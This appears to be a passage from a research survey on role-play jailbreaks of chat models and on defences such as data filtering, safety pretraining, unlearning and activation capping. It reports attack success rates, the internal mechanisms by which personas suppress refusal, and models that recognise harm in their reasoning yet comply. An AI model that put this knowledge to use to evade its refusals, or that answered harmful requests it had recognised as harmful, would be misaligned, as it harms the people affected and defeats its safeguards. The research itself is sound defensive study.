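In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) studied the internals of four open chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. They took 920 harmful requests from the standard benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench and wrote a harmless counterpart for each, with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They then placed both versions inside four role-play prompts of their own.

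The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests without a role, depending on the model and the benchmark, but between 0% and 10.4% with one, averaged over the four prompts. The weakness is not limited to these prompts, since other researchers have published many role-play attacks and ways to generate them automatically. However, a model that doesn't refuse may still give no harmful help, because its answer may be irrelevant or incoherent.

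The researchers tested every combination of three parts of a prompt to see which matters: the character, the fictional situation and the task instructions. On average, adding the situation to the task instructions raised the share of harmful answers by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the task instructions to the situation raised it by 53.7 points. Adding a character to both raised it by only 12.4 points.

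This result counts against the idea that refusal weakens mainly because the prompt names a new speaker. It fits the competing-objectives explanation better, since the situation and the task specify what the model should do more than who it should be. But a model can infer a speaker from a situation as well as from a name, so the result doesn't rule out the persona explanation, and a different kind of character might have a larger effect.

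### A signal that fades before the answer

Chowdhury and colleagues then measured how well each model kept harmful and harmless requests apart. They used the same subtraction of averages that Arditi and colleagues used to find a refusal direction. Let $r$ be the average vector for plain harmful requests minus the average for their harmless counterparts, and let $\delta$ be the same difference when the requests are inside a role-play prompt. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

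$$\rho = \frac{\delta^\top r}{r^\top r}.$$

A score of 1 means the difference is as strong along its original direction as it was without the role, and 0 means nothing is left along that direction. As an example with three numbers instead of thousands, let $r = (3, 4, 0)$. If $\delta = (2, 3, 1)$, the score is $(6 + 12)/25 = 0.72$. If $\delta = (0.4, 0.4, 1)$, it is $2.8/25 \approx 0.11$. The third number in $\delta$ doesn't affect the score because the third number in $r$ is zero.

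The researchers measured this score over the words of the request and over the formatting markers just before the answer, close to where Zhao and colleagues had found the refusal signal. They report late-layer scores on AdvBench for the three models in which role-play overcame some refusals but not others. When a role had overcome a refusal, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 over the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the markers. When the model still refused, the score at the markers was 0.26 to 0.30.

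The models seem to have kept detecting the harm but lost the step from detection to refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues call this proposed step the safety relay. However, part of the drop may come only from the vectors' positions in the text. These models process text from left to right, so instructions that follow the request can affect the vectors just before the answer but not those at the request.

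The comparison with successful refusals also rests on few examples for two of the four prompts, under which Llama refused only four or five of 457 AdvBench requests. The refusals' scores of 0.26 to 0.30 are also low, so a model can refuse even when most of this signal is gone.

### Restoring the refusal

To test whether the fading signal affects the answer, the researchers added the missing part, $\alpha(r - \delta)$, back to the vectors just before the answer, one layer at a time, with $\alpha$ setting the strength. In the example above, $r - \delta$ is $(2.6, 3.6, -1)$, and adding it to the harmful requests at full strength ($\alpha = 1$) restores the original difference.

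At the best settings, the models refused every harmful request that had previously got past them in the role-play. When the researchers instead weakened the signal in plain requests, the models stopped refusing up to 96.8% of them. These results show that the vectors just before the answer can control refusal. But the researchers treat the test as exploratory because they built each correction from the same requests they tested it on and picked the best of many layers and strengths.

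The researchers later built corrections from one set of requests and tested them on another. For prompts with a fictional situation but no character, they left the text unchanged and shifted each model's vectors towards the average for prompts without a fictional situation. This cut harmful answers by 13.2 to 71.7 points, depending on the model. The same correction for the task instructions cut them by 10.9 to 35.0 points. The effects were less consistent when the prompt also included a character. At least 230 of the 258 test requests had appeared in the team's earlier analyses of Llama.

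The corrections made the models refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The correction for the fictional situation raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The corrections therefore increased refusals without restoring the models' ability to distinguish which requests to refuse.

In Llama, a large part of the situation's effect passed through a few attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. When the researchers replaced the outputs of three heads with those from a prompt that lacked the situation, harmful answers fell by 56.2 points. Replacing the outputs of random groups of heads had no comparable effect. Inserting the three heads' outputs from the prompt with the situation into the one without it raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points, so these heads cannot be the whole mechanism.

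Another weakness of the main comparison is that the plain requests came with a standard system message and the role-play prompts did not. For Llama and the two Qwen models, the researchers therefore changed both the role-play framing and the system message. Arditi and colleagues found that a system prompt can make a large difference to refusal in Llama 2, but they used a different message and an edited model.

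Gemma gives a cleaner test because its chat format does not accept system messages and its prompts differed only in the role-play. It scored 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the answer, though the latter score was 0.26 when the model still refused. The comparison of the three parts also kept the system message the same. The missing system message is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but it may have exaggerated the fall in refusals in the other three models.

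### Persona and refusal as separate directions

If a role only weakened the refusal signal, strengthening that signal should be enough to restore refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested this mainly on Falcon-Mamba 7B. Most chatbots are transformers, which use attention heads to retrieve information from earlier tokens. Falcon-Mamba has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in a running summary.

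The researchers found a persona direction by measuring what a role-play prompt adds to the vector of a harmful request. They could then amplify the refusal direction, suppress the persona direction, or do both. The table gives the share of harmful requests that drew an answer another model judged unsafe. The attack on Mistral 7B, a transformer, was stronger than the attack on Falcon-Mamba.

| Model | No change | Refusal amplified | Persona suppressed | Both |
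|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 81.5% | 38.0% | 79.5% | 17.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.0% | 77.0% | 96.0% | 5.0% |

Suppressing the persona did almost nothing by itself to restore refusals, so the persona wasn't the only thing keeping the model from refusing. But amplifying refusal worked much better when the persona was also suppressed, so the persona must interfere with refusal in a way that a stronger refusal signal doesn't overcome.

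The result is weaker on Mistral than it looks in the table. The 5.0% comes from a single run, and against the ordinary role-play prompt, doing both lowered attack success only from 86.0% to 51.0%. In another test on Mistral, amplifying refusal alone raised attack success from 63.5% to 78.0%.

Success rates also vary greatly with the model and the judge. A second judging model put the stronger attack's success on Mistral at 79.0% instead of 97.0%. The same attack succeeded on only 1.0% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. But that model complied with nearly all of Chowdhury and colleagues' requests under some of their prompts, so a model's resistance to one role-play prompt is weak evidence that it will resist another.

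Whether the two directions are separate depends on where researchers look. In Mistral's residual stream, the persona and refusal directions for the stronger attack had a cosine similarity of 0.76. In the output of the attention heads, before the model adds it to the stream, the similarity was −0.02. Suppose that a researcher adds a refusal vector of length 1 and then removes everything along the persona direction. The part of the refusal vector that survives along its own direction is

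$$1 - 0.76^2 \approx 0.42$$

in the residual stream, but almost 1 in the attention output. This helps explain why the combined treatment left attack success at 100% when Bosco and Srinivasan applied it in the stream.

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) induced a persona without a role-play prompt. They found a direction for a compliant character and added it to Llama 3.1 8B's activations at layer 20. The model's refusal rate on 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Amplifying refusal at an earlier layer barely raised the rate, while amplifying it at two later layers brought it back to 65.5%. They conclude that the model still computes a refusal but the persona stops it from being expressed.

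Removing the persona direction at layer 20, where it had been added, restored refusals to 96.8%, but the removal comes immediately after the addition and mostly cancels it. Removing the direction at layer 22 is a better test because it has had two layers to affect the model's computation, and this restored refusals to 85.9%. Removing a random direction at layer 22 had no effect. Adding the persona direction also damaged the model, since 56.2% of its answers were incoherent or otherwise degenerate and only 42.2% got past the refusal in a meaningful way.

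The compliant direction was nearly unrelated to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity of 0.10 in Llama. A model may therefore become more obedient without moving far from its usual character, as the account of role-play as obedience would predict. The compliant direction had a similarity of −0.18 to the refusal direction, while Bosco and Srinivasan's persona direction had a similarity of at least 0.52 to the refusal direction in the same model's residual stream. The two teams defined the persona differently, so there is no single "persona direction" that every role adds.

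### Recognising the harm and answering anyway

When a model writes out its reasoning, the text can show that it recognized a risk but didn't refuse. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Qin and colleagues observed role-playing models giving harmful answers even when their reasoning had acknowledged the risk.

*HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for detecting harmful behaviour in written reasoning, distinguishes between a model that identifies a request as harmful but complies anyway and one that justifies the request as fictional or educational. A role-play prompt already contains the fictional justification. The distinction matters to developers because the first model has recognised the harm, while the second has misjudged the request, or at least its written reasoning suggests so.

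Training on harmless material can be enough to weaken a model's refusals. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that were trained to reason on harmless tasks and then produced reasoning to justify fulfilling requests they had identified as harmful.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a related pattern in reasoning models. The researchers trained a probe to estimate how strongly a model was inclined to refuse at each point in its reasoning. In models with poor safety records, this estimate stayed about as high as in safer models for much of the reasoning, then dropped abruptly at the last tokens. The safer models, including a version of Qwen3, showed little or no drop. Chowdhury and colleagues also found that the signal weakened just before the answer, but the two teams used different measures, and *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* did not study role-play.

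Even an opening refusal may not last. When Bosco and Srinivasan amplified refusal in Falcon-Mamba, 169 of 200 answers to role-play prompts began with a disclaimer, up from 13. At least 28 of those 169 then went on to give the harmful answer. The researchers suggest that this happens because the character remains in the text the model is reading and keeps steering its answer back toward the role. This limits Qi and colleagues' finding that a base model that begins with a refusal usually continues to refuse.

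A developer who counts warnings in a model's reasoning could overestimate its safety. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies a stricter rule, counting a sentence of reasoning as safety-aware only if it identifies the harm and uses that as a reason to refuse, stop or redirect. Even so, written reasoning may not describe how the model reached its answer.

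### Villains who are too nice

Role-play does not always weaken the effect of a model's training. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that leading models portray villains less faithfully than good characters, and do worst with traits such as deceit, manipulation and selfishness, which it attributes to safety training. *RoleCDE* (2026) gave role-playing models dilemmas in which the character's values conflicted with those the models had learned in training. The models tended to follow their training, even when the prompt spelled out the role.

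These studies are compatible with the high success rates above because they tested how well models act a part, whereas the jailbreak studies used prompts designed to get past a refusal. Together with the character's small contribution in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, the acting studies suggest that a role alone often changes less than the instructions that come with it. An unconvincing portrayal of a bigot can still do harm by insulting people.

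### From dangerous instructions to bigotry

Most of this evidence concerns dangerous instructions. Chowdhury and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if it gave concrete help towards a harmful goal. A judge that applied this rule strictly might count a racist speech as harmless because it gives no such help, but the words themselves are harmful, whether or not they are accurate or useful.

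The later stage of the mechanism, where the answer begins, seems more likely than the earlier one to carry over from dangerous requests to hateful ones. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions vary less across kinds of harm than harmfulness directions do. If a role weakens refusal at the later stage, it may do so in much the same way for both.

A role-play request for bigoted content may not trigger as strong a signal of harm in the model as a request for crime instructions. Instructions for a crime are usually just as dangerous inside a story, but a prejudiced monologue may be a legitimate part of one, so a model could reasonably treat the two differently from the start. If a role only adds mild prejudice to an answer the model would have given anyway, repairing the link between recognizing harm and refusing would not help.

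Some tests cover only prejudice. *Desert Camels and Oil Sheikhs* (2024) tested six models for prejudice about Arabs and Westerners in eight categories, and used a classifier to decide whether an answer to a jailbreak had intensified a stereotype. That is a better criterion for bigotry than whether the answer would be useful to a criminal. But answers alone can't show whether a model recognised the prejudice and then failed to refuse.

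*Fairness Testing of Large Language Models in Role-Playing* (2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of the role by comparing ten models' answers to questions with and without a statement assigning one. Removing the statement significantly reduced biased responses in every model, by 23.8% on average. If this is a relative decrease, as the paper's wording suggests, about three quarters of the biased responses would have appeared without any role.

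## Removing the associations from training data or weights

Role-play can only bring out what a model is able to write. If developers could stop prejudice from forming during pretraining, or erase it from the finished weights, the weakening of refusal by role-play would matter much less. The best evidence that developers can keep knowledge out of a model comes from research on biological weapons, where the unwanted material consists of technical facts.

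### Filtering a technical subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on risky biology. They used published facts about viruses and laboratory methods as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Another language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents, and the filter flagged any page that contained at least two of these terms. The strict version discarded every flagged page, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged pages in the last phase of training and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

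The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on the biology questions when they could not see a list of possible answers. The researchers then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over 10,000 steps, and the models still knew little about it. Attackers usually need only a few hundred steps to undo safeguards added after pretraining. Quick relearning is a sign that an ability is still there, so this result suggests that the filter had largely kept the models from learning the material.

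But the filtered models could still use information in a prompt. They answered well when the researchers supplied a passage that contained the answer.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second step to filtering. They removed medical text from the training data of small models and, after every 50 ordinary steps, trained each model to predict some of the removed documents worse. They then measured how many tokens of fine-tuning on medical papers a model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The figure for filtering alone is far lower than O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million, but a model can probably relearn ordinary medical prose much faster than specialist facts about viruses. The extra step also made the model somewhat worse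 at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

### Why prejudice is harder to filter

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works as well against toxicity. They speculate that filtering works for precise facts that a model learns from a small share of its training documents. Tendencies such as using abusive language or complying with harmful requests do not depend on precise knowledge.

Filtering the training data might well keep out an obscure code word for an ethnic group or the plot of a particular conspiracy theory, because these are specific details that appear in relatively few documents. It is less likely to prevent ordinary insults, because a model that knows the name of a group and the word "thieves" can combine them even if it has never seen anyone do so.

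Prejudice also lacks a vocabulary that a filter could search for. A list of terms works for filtering out virology because few pages on other subjects use several of those terms. The sentence about asylum and elections that passed all four of Stranisci and colleagues' filters contained only everyday words.

In the invented Norlander example, a filter that deleted all 1,000 sentences from the hateful forum would cut the probability of "thieves" after "Norlanders are" ninefold, from 0.03 to 0.0033, the figure for ordinary pages. That is still well above the Sudlanders' 0.001. To match that, the filter would also have to find and delete about 21 of the remaining 30 sentences, which are in newspapers, travel guides and other ordinary pages. Some of those sentences may be accurate reports of a trial.

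A ninefold reduction could be very useful when a model assesses job applicants and nobody has mentioned prejudice. It would help less against role-play, because a user can restore the association the filter removed by describing a character who thinks all Norlanders steal, much as the passage supplied the missing biology. A would-be attacker may not be able to find such a passage, but anyone who wants a bigoted speech already knows the stereotype.

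### What a stricter filter would cost

O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they also lost some harmless text about biology. Applying the same policy to prejudiced text would most affect the people it is meant to protect. Routine filters already remove a disproportionate amount of African American English and of harmless writing about LGBTQ people, and a stricter filter that relied on similar classifiers would probably remove more.

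A model that has read little hateful text may also become worse at recognising it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Longpre and colleagues, which found that filtering toxic pages out of pretraining data made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects. A chatbot that can't recognise an insult is less likely to refuse to write it and can't help a moderator detect it.

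A filtered model may be able to get some of the missing knowledge from an outside source. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter dangerous biology out of its model and then let trusted users connect the model to a database on the subject. A moderator could similarly give a filtered model a glossary of slurs, though this would not help it recognise contempt expressed in ordinary words.

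### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li and colleagues added toxic text to the training data instead of filtering it out. They reasoned that a model might be easier to control if it started with a clearer representation of toxicity, because earlier work had found that DPO bypasses the parts of a model that produce toxic text without removing them.

Their reasoning starts from the fact that a model has to represent more features of text than it has dimensions to put them in, so the directions for different features overlap. They define the entanglement of feature $i$, whose direction is the unit vector $v_i$, as its largest overlap with any other feature:

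$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

If the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for anatomy, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from anatomy. This may worsen its harmless answers about medicine. In a toy network with four dimensions, Li and colleagues found that rare patterns were more entangled than common ones, and became less entangled as the researchers added examples of them.

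They then trained one-billion-parameter models on C4, a filtered collection of web text, mixed with posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. Small classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activations of the 25% model than from those of the model trained on C4 alone, which supports the idea that training on toxic text gives a model a clearer representation of toxicity.

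The table compares the model trained without 4chan data with the one trained with 10% 4chan data, under several ways of reducing toxicity. Scores come from Perspective and run from 0 to 100. ToxiGen is a set of texts, some of them hostile, about 13 demographic groups. Steering shifts the outputs of 30 attention heads away from toxicity as the model generates text.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | *RealToxicityPrompts*, no 4chan | *RealToxicityPrompts*, 10% 4chan |
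|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it, but it was less toxic after every treatment. Steered models were least toxic when 4chan made up 10% of their training data. Larger shares increased their toxicity, though they remained less toxic than the steered model trained without 4chan.

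Comparing the models under strong steering makes the 4chan model look better than it should, because strong steering also did more damage to that model. Its average penalty for predicting ordinary text rose from 2.62 to 3.23, while the other model's rose from 2.60 to 2.88. It is fairer to compare weak steering of the 4chan model with medium steering of the other. The 4chan model still had lower toxicity on ToxiGen (16.3 against 28.3) and a slightly lower penalty (2.65 against 2.72), while toxicity on *RealToxicityPrompts* was about the same (20.1 against 20.4).

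This result supports suppressing toxic associations but gives little support for removing them. The 4chan model keeps more toxic material in its weights, so it would be the worse of the two if a prompt got past the suppression. Li and colleagues tested this with an attack that automatically searches for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 82% of requests to the 4chan model and 80% of requests to the other model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 38.5% and 46%, respectively, but with only 200 requests, that gap could be due to chance.

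The scores also measure only toxic wording. A model trained on hundreds of millions of words from a racist message board may well learn new stereotypes along with the insults, and steering it away from abusive language could leave those stereotypes in its polite answers.

### Marking harmful text instead of deleting it

Developers can also keep hateful text in the training data and attach a label to it. In conditional training, the model learns to predict

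$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{label},\ \text{text so far}),$$

where the label gives a judgement of the text, such as "toxic" or "harmless". When the model is in use, the developer puts the harmless label first. The model can still learn from the hateful text what hatred looks like, but it learns to associate that language with a label that it normally won't see.

In 2023 Prabhumoye and colleagues proposed two ways to label text for toxicity, by adding either a toxicity score or a sentence stating whether the text is toxic. Li and colleagues tested both. On ToxiGen, the labels cut toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0. On RealToxicityPrompts, they cut it only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1. The sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts tend to lead to abuse, and a label is only one piece of evidence about what comes next. CTRL's Wikipedia label had the same weakness. A role-play prompt could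 outweigh a label in the same way.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined labels with a large amount of rewritten text. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and treated them according to the score:

- Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 so that they explained the harm. A page offering a postcard of a lynching in Duluth in 1920, for instance, became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism.
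- Pages with scores of 4 and 5 became dialogues in which somebody makes a harmful request and the other speaker declines and explains why. The researchers then turned these dialogues into educational articles, which they call moral education.
- A special tag, inserted at random points, marked harmful passages that stayed in the data.

The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. Right after pretraining, the standard model gave harmful continuations to 44% of unsafe prompts, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained one. They then gave all the models the same kind of safety training, which hid the gap because every model now refused nearly all harmful requests. The gap returned when they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics.

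| Pretraining data | Harmful answers after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Tags added and used to choose the output | about 8% |

Training on only the safest pages made the model slightly worse than no filtering at all. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. The safest pages may also have been less varied. Either way, the result fits O'Brien and colleagues' view that filters cannot remove tendencies.

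The method in the last row uses the tag while the model writes. The program keeps several candidate continuations and checks the probability the model assigns to the tag coming next after each one. If four candidates have tag probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.02 and 0.01, the program drops the first two and continues with the more plausible of the other two. This check runs at every step, so a long prompt cannot dilute its effect as it can with a label at the start. But the program always keeps half of the candidates, so if a role has made them all hateful, it will keep hateful text unless it also ends the answer when the model writes the tag itself.

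When the researchers introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, about 30% of answers were harmful after the mathematics, nearly four times as many as when they used it from the start of pretraining.

Rewriting is attractive for reducing prejudice because it keeps the history but changes the context in which a group's name appears. However, the model that writes the new text has prejudices too. In Kondapally and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B was one of the models that rated tweets in standard English above the same tweets in African American English, and training on about 100 billion tokens of its text could pass that preference on.

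Maini and colleagues report no loss of general ability. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirm that the model's safety survives fine-tuning well, but they find the model much less capable than SmolLM2, an ordinary model with the same architecture. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because another team trained SmolLM2 and the gap may come from the amount or choice of training text rather than the safety measures.

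Shang and colleagues also found a way to avoid most of the loss. They had SmolLM2 answer safety prompts and trained it to match the safer model's probabilities for each token of its own answers. SmolLM2 then averaged 48.2% on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, against 27.4% for the safer model. Later fine-tuning raised its rate of harmful answers by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.6 points for a model given ordinary safety training. This method takes less computation than pretraining a new model, but SmolLM2 had already been pretrained, so there is no reason to think it lost the associations it had learned.

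### When to intervene

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same methods but varied when they introduced them. They trained each model on 600 billion tokens, adding the rewritten pages, refusals and tags from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, the model trained only on safe pages.

Before any further training, the model trained only on safe pages was the least safe of the four, as Maini and colleagues also found. The best starting point depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% of training produced the safest base models. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at around 20% worked best. When the program used the tags to choose between candidates, including them from the beginning worked better.

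Early tags also made safe and harmful text easier to tell apart inside the model, presumably because the model had more time to learn what the tag meant. Sam and colleagues speculate that a delay helps with ordinary sampling because a model taught about safety before it understands language and the world may learn shallow rules.

The starting point also changes how many rewritten pages and refusals a model is trained on. Sam and colleagues point out that training on more of this material did not consistently make a model safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results.

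### Unlearning toxicity

Changing the original pretraining data cannot help a model that has already been trained. An early approach was to continue pretraining on harmless documents, as *RealToxicityPrompts* did with GPT-2. Luo and colleagues' experiments with an artificial grammar suggest that such training stops the unwanted output long before it erases whatever in the model produces it.

Unlearning tries to reach the internal representations directly. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), uses two collections of text. One contains what the model should forget and the other contains ordinary writing that it should still handle well. Training minimises

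$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}.$$

For text to be forgotten, the first term measures the distance between the model's internal vector $h$ and a fixed random vector $c\,u$:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \|h - c\,u\|^2.$$

Minimising the first term replaces a meaningful vector with noise, so later layers get no useful information from it. The second term keeps the vectors for ordinary text close to those of the original model, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

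Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, built a version of this method for dangerous knowledge and then tried it on toxicity. It reduced toxic output by only 2% to 3%.

To find out why, they trained a separate probe for toxicity at each of several layers of Llama 3.1 8B. For most pairs of layers, the probes' directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The representation of toxicity therefore changes across layers, and if it is scrambled in one place, other layers can still use it. Facts seem more localised, since earlier research had traced recall of a fact to particular words and ranges of layers.

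The new method works on nine layers at once, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the network. At each layer $i$, let $\phi_i$ be the direction that the probe found and $h_i$ the vector at the last token of a toxic sentence. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \sum_i (\phi_i^\top h_i)^2.$$

A sentence with a projection of 2 at one layer adds 4 to the sum, and one with a projection of 0.2 adds 0.04, so training concentrates on reducing the largest projections. The sum is zero when no toxic sentence has a component along the toxicity direction in any of the nine layers. This training resembles subtracting a direction from the residual stream, except that the change is stored in the weights.

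Atil and colleagues tested the method on versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Olmo with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models continued the most challenging prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, and a classifier scored their continuations. Toxicity fell by 6% to 24%, depending on the model. In Llama, changing one or two layers had almost no effect, while changing three or more usually worked better.

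To check whether the models had lost other abilities, the researchers combined toxicity with accuracy on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%:

$$S = (1 - \text{toxicity}) \times \frac{\text{accuracy} - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

A model with a toxicity of 0.2 and an accuracy of 62.5% scores $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40$. Llama's score rose from 0.34 to 0.43, while the other three models gained 0.02 or 0.03. The paper lists Mistral among the models with the strongest gains, but its score rose only from 0.32 to 0.34, so it probably lost some general knowledge as its toxicity fell.

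Even the best of these results does not show that the associations were removed. The researchers trained the probes on data from the same project that produced the classifier, so both may miss the same kinds of toxicity. They did not retrain the models on toxic text to see how quickly the toxicity returned. A model whose vectors no longer point along nine known directions may still represent toxicity along others, just as models turned out to represent refusal along more than one direction.

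The method also does not target the associations themselves. Its examples of what to forget are toxic sentences, and a sentence that politely links Norlanders with theft would not be included.

### The missing role-play tests

None of these experiments shows that a method resists role-play, because the researchers did not assign the model a character in their main tests. The table lists what they used instead.

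| Method | Main tests |
|---|---|
| Filtering out risky biology | Direct questions, worked examples, automatically optimised text, passages with the answer, hostile and harmless fine-tuning |
| Toxic pretraining data with steering | Openings that tend to lead to toxic text, automatically optimised text |
| Safety pretraining | Direct harmful requests, automatically optimised text, harmless fine-tuning |
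| Multi-layer unlearning | Openings that tend to lead to toxic text |

Some of these tests are harder than role-play in one respect, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights and a prompt can't. The biology filter's resistance to fine-tuning is therefore strong evidence that a persona couldn't recover the missing facts either. That argument doesn't apply to bigotry, because a model needs few facts to play a bigot.

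O'Brien and colleagues ran the closest test to role-play, using models from Maini and colleagues' project. Their prompts began with a series of examples, which can shift a model's behaviour much as a character description does, and they found the models vulnerable. In some cases, hostile fine-tuning also worked about as well on the filtered versions as on unfiltered ones, although Maini and colleagues had found that the effects of safety pretraining survived harmless fine-tuning.

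Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by giving Deshpande and colleagues' personas to two models that differ only in their pretraining data, then comparing how often the models answer and how hostile the answers are. The test should include characters whose descriptions mention no prejudice, because a prompt that describes a character's hatred would supply the association that was removed from the data.

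## Strengthening the suppression and its costs

Developers who cannot remove an association from a model can still make it harder to bring out with a prompt. They can adjust the model's internal vectors as it writes, change its default character, train it to stay cautious later in an answer, or check its text with a separate program. All these methods leave the association in the weights. They can also hinder people who have good reasons to want a prejudiced character.

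### Keeping a model near the Assistant

After finding the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues used it to stop models from moving too far from their usual character. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum for how strongly the residual stream points towards the Assistant. Let $v$ be the axis, scaled to length 1, $h$ the vector at one token, and $\tau$ the minimum. The program makes this replacement:

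$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(v^\top h - \tau,\ 0).$$

If the projection $v^\top h$ is already at least $\tau$, the program leaves $h$ unchanged. Suppose $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $\tau = 1$. The vector $(0.5, 0.25, 3)$ has a projection of 0.5, so the program adds $0.5v$ to get $(0.8, 0.65, 3)$, which has a projection of 1. A vector with a projection of 1.4 stays the same, whereas ordinary steering would shift both vectors by the same amount.

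To choose $\tau$, the researchers measured the projections of 912,000 answers, some from the ordinary Assistant and some in a role. They tried several percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. It was also close to the average for ordinary answers. The axis is defined so that ordinary answers project further along it than role-played ones on average, so the researchers probably counted the percentile down from the Assistant end. If so, capping alters most role-played answers, not only the extreme ones.

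Capping helped only when the researchers applied it to several layers at once. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 pairs of a persona and a harmful question, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. Without capping, the personas drew harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the questions, so a cut of that size would leave roughly 26% to 35%.

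Capping did not lower the models' scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. But Lu and colleagues used these same tests to choose the layers and the threshold, so the trade-off may be worse on new prompts. The team included Anthropic researchers but tested other companies' open models, not Claude.

None of the four ability tests measures the quality of fiction, which capping seems most likely to damage. Lu and colleagues sorted the user messages that moved models away from the Assistant, and one group consisted of requests to write in a particular voice.

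*Many Are My Names* (2026) concludes that role-play and story writing may depend partly on the same machinery, so suppressing one could suppress the other. It examined a group of internal features that, with two exceptions, were almost inactive when a model answered as the Assistant. On average, 19% of these features' activation came from role-play and 76% from story writing.

In one example from their steering experiments, Lu and colleagues told Llama to play an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment. Llama recommended vandalism and cyberattacks. When they steered it towards the Assistant, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead. That answer is safer, but it may not suit a thriller writer who needs the character to be a villain.

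Developers could avoid this drawback by measuring the projection without changing it. Lu and colleagues suggest using the measurement as a warning that a model is drifting from its intended character. Measuring and changing the projection both require control of the running model, so someone who downloads the weights can leave the safeguard out.

### Training a safe character into the weights

Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, tried to change the default character itself. They had a large model, Qwen3-Max, invent a kind and honest person who never offends anyone and is competent at almost any task. Qwen3-Max then played that character and answered 609 questions from two personality tests and a survey of social values.

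The researchers chose such questions because the answers help show which character the model is playing. By Bayes' rule, an answer is strong evidence for a character if that character would often give it and others rarely would. Asking for the capital of France would be a poor test, because a saint and a bigot would both say Paris. Bayes' rule also describes how a prompt selects a character.

Qwen3-Max also turned the test questions into everyday situations. The statement "I make friends easily" became a question about attending a gathering in a new neighbourhood. Another 240 examples contained refusals of harmful requests, with reasons that suited the character. The training data did not describe the character, so the models had to learn it from the answers.

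For comparison, Pang and colleagues trained other copies of the models on ordinary conversations and plain refusals of the same 240 requests. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for this refusal training and the second is for the safe role. The middle column shows the results when the researchers supplied the first words of a compliant answer.

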